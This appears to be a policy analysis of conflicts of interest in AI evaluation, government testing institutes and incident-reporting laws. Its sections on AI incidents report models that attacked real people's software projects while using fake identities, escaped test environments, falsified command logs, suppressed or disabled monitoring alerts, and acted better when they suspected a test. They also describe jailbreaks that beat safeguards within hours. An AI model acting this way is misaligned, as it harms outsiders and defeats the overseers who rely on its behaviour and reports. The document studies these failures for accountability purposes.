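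Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. That removes the most obvious financial conflict, but Fathom's standing still depends on the success of the IVO model it has spent two years promoting. Hadfield is a senior adviser to Fathom, and California has appointed her to a group of AI experts, according to Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI*. Clark works for a company that IVOs would inspect.

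These interests are a good reason to judge each proposal by its design instead of by its supporters' reputations. The table lists five design features and the evidence for each.

| Design feature | Distortion it addresses | Evidence | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Companies choose lenient auditors, who are lenient to win work | Good evidence from Gujarat, but only as part of a package | Few auditors are qualified, and developers can leave a voluntary scheme |
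| Pooled fees | Auditors depend on the client's money | The same trial; S&P's ratings also rose after it began charging issuers | Someone has to collect the money, and developers would still control access |
| Rotation | Auditors become too close to a client or defend their own past work | Weak; Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reports | New auditors need months to learn a company's systems |
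| Rechecks | Auditors skip tests or invent results | Good evidence from the Gujarat package, with tentative signs of a separate effect | A second team can check facts more easily than an overall risk rating |
| Auditor liability | Auditors bear little of the cost of their mistakes | Little direct evidence | Small auditors can't pay for large disasters and may avoid the riskiest models |

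## Are government testing units free of these conflicts?

UK AISI and CAISI don't sell models or depend on developers' fees, so they avoid the conflict that made Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies lenient. But they usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and they work for governments that may have their own reasons to prefer certain results.

### Testing by permission

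UK AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express). CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that doesn't want a government to test its next model can decline to sign.

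The developers that do cooperate give UK AISI access that ordinary customers can't get. The institute can switch off the filters that block requests for hacking help, so it can measure what a model would do for an attacker who got past them. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), all six of whom work at the institute, also used the full written reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But they lacked the training information they needed to explain with confidence why the models misbehaved. A developer can give testers broad access to a finished model and still withhold the records that would show whether its own training caused the problem.

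Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can test them without the developer's permission. In one comparison, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developers of those two models could not shorten the test or limit its scope.

CAISI mostly looks for dangers to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons. UK AISI covers more, including how chatbots persuade people, what they tell voters, and whether models would sabotage safety research. In July 2026, it described its attempts to get past the monitors that leading developers use inside their companies. This is a good use of a government's access because METR found some of Anthropic's weakest evidence in that area.

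Hatheway thinks CAISI's security tests may well be rigorous but doesn't consider them independent of industry. She points out that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. An office with that job has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even though none of them pays it.

### Safeguards that fell within hours

In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute later jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours and Fable 5 within hours, although CNAS doesn't describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal.

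It isn't clear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testers had found similar jailbreaks. But a small public body quickly got past both companies' safeguards, and neither company could say that a competitor had done it.

The public learned of the Fable 5 result from Anthropic's system card. Anthropic deserves credit for including it, but the company was describing a government's test of its product in its own words. CAISI's favorable view of Fable 5's safeguards also reached the public through Anthropic. Unless the government unit also publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell what the developer left out.

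UK AISI now often publishes under its own name, including results unfavorable to developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests run before the model's public release. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses. The institute found that Astra did this without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

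On December 1, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its simulation of a well-defended company network, in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The newest model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks by then, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. The reply is fair, since the institute had turned the safeguards off. But customers could buy the model before they could read the government's findings.

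### A government test that attacked real people

UK AISI has also had to investigate itself. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been asking seven models to break into simulated networks, and over the previous three days some of the agents had started acting against real people and organizations.

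In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, its instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and found the problem through its general security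 monitoring.

So UK AISI stood to look better if the model was to blame, and Anthropic if the test was. Anthropic's first public statement leaned toward faulting the test. It said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

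Anthropic was much harder on the model in its later assessment, calling the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports. The company and the institute had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unedited transcripts. The two organizations discussed their findings but published separate analyses on October 23.

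### Where the two accounts differ

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it honestly believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person. Then they either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

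After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It attacked anyway in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A misunderstanding doesn't explain these attacks, so the institute's poor instructions aren't solely to blame.

In its own study, Anthropic replayed the original run from one point and found that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0–13% of replays, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

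| Question | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs went wrong? | 10 of 122, including one by GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs |
| How often does Mythos 5 attack in simulations? | In 60% of runs, across 100 new scenarios | In 83% of replays of the original run |
| Why do newer Claude models attack less? | Perhaps better alignment, perhaps because they suspect a test | Better alignment training may have contributed |
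| Would monitoring catch it? | The model's biased reasoning can make this harder | Its internal systems would have flagged it immediately |

The counts agree, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) doesn't dispute that the model affected real people. The disagreement about newer models matters more because Anthropic is selling them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two explanations. In the institute's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models wondered whether they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which had done so in just 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in real use.

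Anthropic's suggestion could still be right. A testing unit also gets more money and attention when models look dangerous, so the institute isn't perfectly neutral either. But it published the figures on test awareness, so readers could see why it hesitated. Without an outside tester, the drop from 60% to almost nothing would have been very persuasive as marketing.

Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic had earlier concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. Anthropic's newer claim about monitoring concerns a different incident and perhaps different monitors, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. Still, a customer who read only the newer claim would be too confident in Anthropic's monitoring.

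Anthropic's account also includes a detail missing from UK AISI's first account. In August, UK AISI wrote that no agent had tried to attack its systems. In October, Anthropic reported that in six of the eight other runs it examined, Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. Both statements can be true if that computer was part of the exercise. But the institute had an interest in saying that its own systems had been left alone, and the password guessing was reported only after Anthropic, which had a different interest, examined the runs.

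UK AISI told the public about the incident a week after discovering it, and listed its own mistakes. It also asked METR for an independent review and has been sharing its transcripts. That is a better record than most companies have. But the institute helped set the scope of that review, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

### Scarce people, scarce tests

Both units compete for staff with the companies they test. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs now go straight into private companies, which also own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

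Too little computing power can make a model look safer than it is. In the Zero Energy tests, half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took longer than about 42.6 hours. A tester with only enough computing power for 40 hours per run would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.

Good tests are scarce too. The institute had planned to use the Zero Energy network for several months, but models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it. The institute then had no harder network to measure how much further they could go.

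When a country has only one such unit, a single accident can stop its most dangerous tests. After July, UK AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. During the suspension, AISI tested Astra for unauthorized attacks in a full simulation. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it also wrote that its tool results were fake, so nobody can say how it would have behaved if it had believed they were real.

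The institute used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run those simulations, including the ones that tested OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that this distorted the results, but a government comparing two companies' models shouldn't need a model from either company to run the test. All eight models in the comparison came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it can't show whether Google's or Meta's would have done better. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents.

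### What governments want

An intelligence agency may want a vulnerability to stay open. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American computers and also breaks into foreign ones. If it learned how to take over an AI agent that a foreign ministry used, it would lose a source of intelligence by telling the developer. The NSA has previously kept a flaw in Windows to itself, and the criminals behind the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, exploited that flaw with a stolen NSA hacking tool.

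According to Hatheway, the White House considered having the NSA help oversee reviews of new models. Britain has a similar overlap, since its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design of Zero Energy, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The public evidence so far suggests openness, although the public can't see what an intelligence agency decides not to announce. On the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged British organizations to reassess their risks, which an agency that wanted to exploit the finding quietly would be unlikely to do.

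Governments also want their own companies to win. The Trump administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. A report that a Chinese model is behind helps with that aim, unlike a report that an American model is dangerous. In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking. It would be unfair to dismiss the result because of this interest, especially since UK AISI's own comparison found that open models were catching up, but it would be more convincing if a country with no stake in the race had repeated it.

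The timing of a result can also be political. The British prime minister already had the Zero Energy findings from UK AISI when he declared, the day before they were published, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. An alarming test result helps a leader who wants tougher rules. But the report doesn't read like propaganda, because the institute warned in it that the network had no human defenders, that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended, and that few real companies have networks like it.

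### A voluntary framework with secret terms

In May, Hatheway worried that a federal review of new models would have no consequences, and objected that the White House might design it with the companies under review. The executive order that President Trump signed in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a license.

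Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The argument is persuasive. A developer may legally launch a model without asking, but launching without approval would be reckless if officials can take the model offline three days later. Companies will plan around that possibility, even though there are only two cases and the government may use this power rarely.

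Under a normal licensing law, applicants know what they have to show, how long the decision will take and where they can appeal. The administration was still refusing to release information about its framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). If officials cleared one company's model in five days and held a rival's for the full 30, outsiders couldn't tell whether the officials had found a real danger in the second model or were doing the first company a favor.

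Some secrecy is reasonable because a published list of tests would help developers train their models to pass them. But that doesn't justify hiding how long each review took, which general subjects it covered, or whether officials asked for changes. Publishing those facts would reveal no dangerous information and would make favoritism much easier to spot.

### What only a state can do

Private evaluators can't replace governments, because only a law can make an unwilling company open its records. METR can ask OpenAI for its records, while the European Commission now has legal powers over AI models. The weakness of voluntary access is therefore a reason to give public testers more power rather than abandon them.

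Governments also know things that no private tester does. An intelligence agency might know, for example, that a terrorist group has a pathogen and the right equipment but is stuck on one step. A model that explains that step would be far more dangerous than a public rating would suggest. But officials can't publish the reason for their rating, so the public has to take it on trust, as in the Fable 5 dispute. An outside expert with a security clearance could check such a rating and state publicly whether the secret evidence supported it.

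CNAS proposes a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA would rate jailbreaks. The two agencies would receive every report, share the results across the government and authorize publication. They would also meet the developers once a month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

Under this arrangement, researchers would know where to send a jailbreak, and no developer would make the final judgment about its own product. In June, officials could have repeated Amazon's work and tried it on weaker models before deciding whether to act. Instead, Anthropic made that comparison itself, after its models were already offline.

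The proposal does less to address the government's own conflicts. The NSA would help decide when the public learns of a flaw that the agency might want to use, and CNAS sets no deadline for that decision. A researcher might need the government's consent to publish, much as she needs the company's under Anthropic's bounty, and could wait just as long. CNAS also describes no way for a company or a researcher to appeal a rating.

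A few changes would help reduce these conflicts. The NSA could lend its expertise without voting on disclosure. CAISI could publish the date and severity of each jailbreak, but not the technique, after 45 days, the period the CERT Coordination Center chose for software in 2000. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to sign for it, and CAISI would publish the number of delays each year.

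UK AISI could also rate a sample of the same jailbreaks without seeing the American scores. The two units have tested models together since 2024, so they would be used to such an arrangement. Britain has its own interests, including Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, but they are not the same as Washington's. If CAISI regularly rated jailbreaks lower than UK AISI did for companies in favor with the White House, and higher for companies out of favor, this would be hard to explain as a difference of technical opinion.

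## What must developers report by law, and who can check?

CNAS wants government agencies to receive every report of a jailbreak. Existing laws require much less. In California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but they are the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although some duties in Illinois start a year later. In the EU, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, explains how developers can comply.

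### What counts as an incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which it defines as one of four events:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
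- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight.

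New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
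| Trigger | One of the four events | The same | The same | A serious incident; the Code also names serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | The same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
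| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2028 | Anonymous yearly totals from 2029 | Reports are generally confidential |
| Who first judges severity | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
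| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and test models; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |

California, New York and Illinois all shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Otherwise, developers have 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, a difference that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, describes as a marked departure from California's rule. When the reporting period starts may matter as much as its length. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered nothing until it finished investigating.

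The American fines are tiny for a leading developer. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue would earn enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 17 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine for it would be $900 million. The states' penalty sections also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, although a smaller company that trains a large enough model has to report incidents too.

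### One break-in under all four laws

Suppose a developer is testing a research model that it doesn't plan to release. The model gets out of its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies some private code. Nobody is hurt, and the victim spends $3 million on repairs. The developer discovers this on March 1, 2027.

Most of the three states' definition clearly doesn't fit this incident. Nobody stole the model's weights. The developer lost control of the model, but nobody was killed or injured. The damage is far below $1 billion, so it would be hard to say that a catastrophic risk had materialized. If the model did nothing to deceive its developer, the company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to report its model's hack of another business to any of the three states.

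The answer might change if the model had falsified records of its commands, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face attack. A hacking test isn't designed to provoke that kind of deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. But the developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that has just published a report calling the risk very low would have an obvious reason to say no. If it said yes, it would have to report the deception in New York and Illinois by March 4 and in California by March 16.

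The research model might also be outside the laws' scope. They cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a very capable model could fall below the threshold if it was trained efficiently. New York's law applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a prototype kept only on a company's computers in California.

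The state laws don't exempt a model just because the company uses it only internally. They also require large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A state could learn of the break-in from these summaries even if it wasn't a reportable incident. But the summaries are confidential and cover only assessments the company has made.

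The EU's Code fits the break-in better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if nobody is hurt. The report would be due within five days, by March 6, though the developer would still have to judge whether the breach was serious. The larger problem is that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that its whole test was exempt.

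The American laws probably cover the test but may not require a report of what happened. The EU's rules call for a report of this kind of event, though they may not apply to the test.

### The audit that Illinois requires

Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond other states' laws. Some press reports that no law requires outside review of AI developers are therefore out of date. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In those states, a developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, and it can comply by saying that none were involved.

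From January 1, 2028, each large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor to check whether it follows the part of the law on safety frameworks. These are the published rules companies use to manage catastrophic risks. The auditor gets unredacted copies of everything the company has published under the law, and other materials it reasonably needs. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

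The law forbids paying an auditor based on the result, and it disqualifies an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law also doesn't define "financial interest." An auditor who owns the developer's stock presumably has one, but a consulting firm that makes a lot of money helping clients use the developer's models is a less clear case.

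The auditor mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. Illinois lists ten subjects that a framework has to cover, including how the company finds and responds to incidents. But the company decides what to promise about each, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. The auditor doesn't have to test any models.

The audit doesn't cover the part of the law on incident reports. An auditor might notice that a company had ignored its own procedure for identifying incidents, but nobody has to check whether the company was right to decide that a particular break-in wasn't reportable.

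### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, no state had previously sued specifically over the attacks. The case relies on two general legal claims, neither of which requires the state to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident.

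California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges the company promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

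The complaint says OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office calls them "cyber incidents", but they probably varied more than that label suggests, and some may have been minor.

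OpenAI says it has not found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. California disagrees, citing an agent that got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A list of the 80 cases, with a sentence on what each agent did, would help the public judge who is right.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His objection to OpenAI being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins.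 But the independent report is a weak defense against this suit, because the state is accusing OpenAI of carelessness and OpenAI's agreement with METR ruled out assessing how the company had responded.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company around the beginning of October as part of a broader inquiry into its security incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the company's answers as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can give many briefings and still withhold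 important documents.

No court has ruled on any of this. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer.

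The evidence from the lawsuit may matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the exchange of documents before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would cover the questions that METR's agreement excluded, unless OpenAI settles first.

California also has a stake in the outcome. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives California a reason to go easy on OpenAI, although an elected attorney general may also gain from suing an unpopular company.

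### The European Commission's inquiries

In October, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their models' break-ins. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organizations in the EU.

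Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by December 6, when Stanciuc (2026) covered the inquiries in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

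Any case over these incidents would raise the question of how far the AI Act's research exemption extends. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is somewhat persuasive, because a developer sells models in Europe from the same research program and is expected under the Code to manage risks before release as well. But the exemption would offer little protection if it stopped applying whenever a test went wrong. The companies could also point out that the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

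Politics may affect the outcome too. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine could start a trade dispute. The Commission therefore has a reason to avoid a formal finding regardless of the evidence.

### Employees who speak up

If a developer wrongly decides that an incident isn't reportable, its employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

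The law also limits whom the employee can tell and still be protected. The list includes the attorney general, federal authorities, and the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators. A safety researcher who told METR about a faulty monitor would have no clear protection under SB 53, even if METR was working inside the company.

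An engineer outside the safety team who found the same fault wouldn't be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation to the government. That law might not help if the monitor was dangerous but legal, which is quite possible because the laws require so little monitoring.

California's protection for covered employees is fairly strong. Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In court, employees only have to show that speaking up probably contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. This burden of proof matters when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, as they do over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

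Illinois's SB 315 gives the same group of employees similar rights and also lets them report to the state's emergency agency. But it leaves out California's rule about the burden of proof and creates no private right to sue, so an employee would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act and protects contractors and former workers as well as current employees. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco.

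### Would these laws make developers look less?

A duty to report bad findings can discourage a company from looking for them, as Polinsky and Shavell showed for product risks. Keeping the reports confidential weakens this effect. In the earlier invented example, testing was worth $1 million to a developer that bore 10% of the harm, before counting the $15 million in sales it lost each time it publicly announced a flaw. If it could report confidentially instead, it might spend $2 million on legal fees and staff time for each flaw. With a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, the average cost would be $200,000, and testing would still be worth $800,000.

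Because these reports are confidential, customers learn nothing from them, and the public can't tell whether a company has obeyed the law. In October, for example, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That resembles the fourth event in California's definition, but outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report or decided it didn't have to.

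The duty to report also begins only after a company knows about an incident, so a company that never searches its records can't miss the deadline. But the rule also lets a company search old records, as Anthropic did when it found break-ins from months earlier, without worrying that it is already late.

California's suit could discourage developers from counting losses of control or encourage them to do it. One of the state's most damaging facts is OpenAI's own count of more than 80, so a lawyer at another company might now advise against making such a count. But the state also accuses OpenAI of monitoring its tests too little, and a company that avoided counting could face the same accusation. The suit's effect will probably depend on whether the court treats OpenAI's count as evidence of carelessness or of an honest attempt to find out what went wrong.

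The simplest way to encourage developers to look for problems and report them is to base reporting requirements on what happened instead of on predicted harm. A law could require a report within 72 hours whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission, even if it does no damage. This might produce many reports of trivial events, such as an agent guessing the password to an abandoned test account, but developers could instead list those once every three months.

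A law could also require developers to keep records of every test in which an agent could reach the internet, and to search those records regularly for break-ins. An auditor could check the search by planting a few fake break-ins in the records and counting how many the developer finds. Anthropic's first search in July missed one of its four real incidents, so even a developer that is trying hard could learn from such a check.

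Limited legal protection for prompt reports would make developers less afraid of creating evidence against themselves. American pilots who accidentally break a rule can often avoid a fine or suspension if they report it to NASA within ten days. A state could similarly promise not to seek penalties over an incident if the developer reported it on time, stopped the activity and fixed the cause. Such a promise would have given OpenAI a good reason to report its agents' unauthorized internet access in May, well before they attacked anyone.

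The protection should not cover incidents that a company hides or warnings that it ignores, and victims should still be able to sue. Removing liability to victims would recreate the problem with Illinois's SB 3444.

Illinois could make its law much stronger by extending the yearly audit to incident reporting. The auditor would read a sample of the incidents a company decided not to report and tell the state how many the company should have reported.
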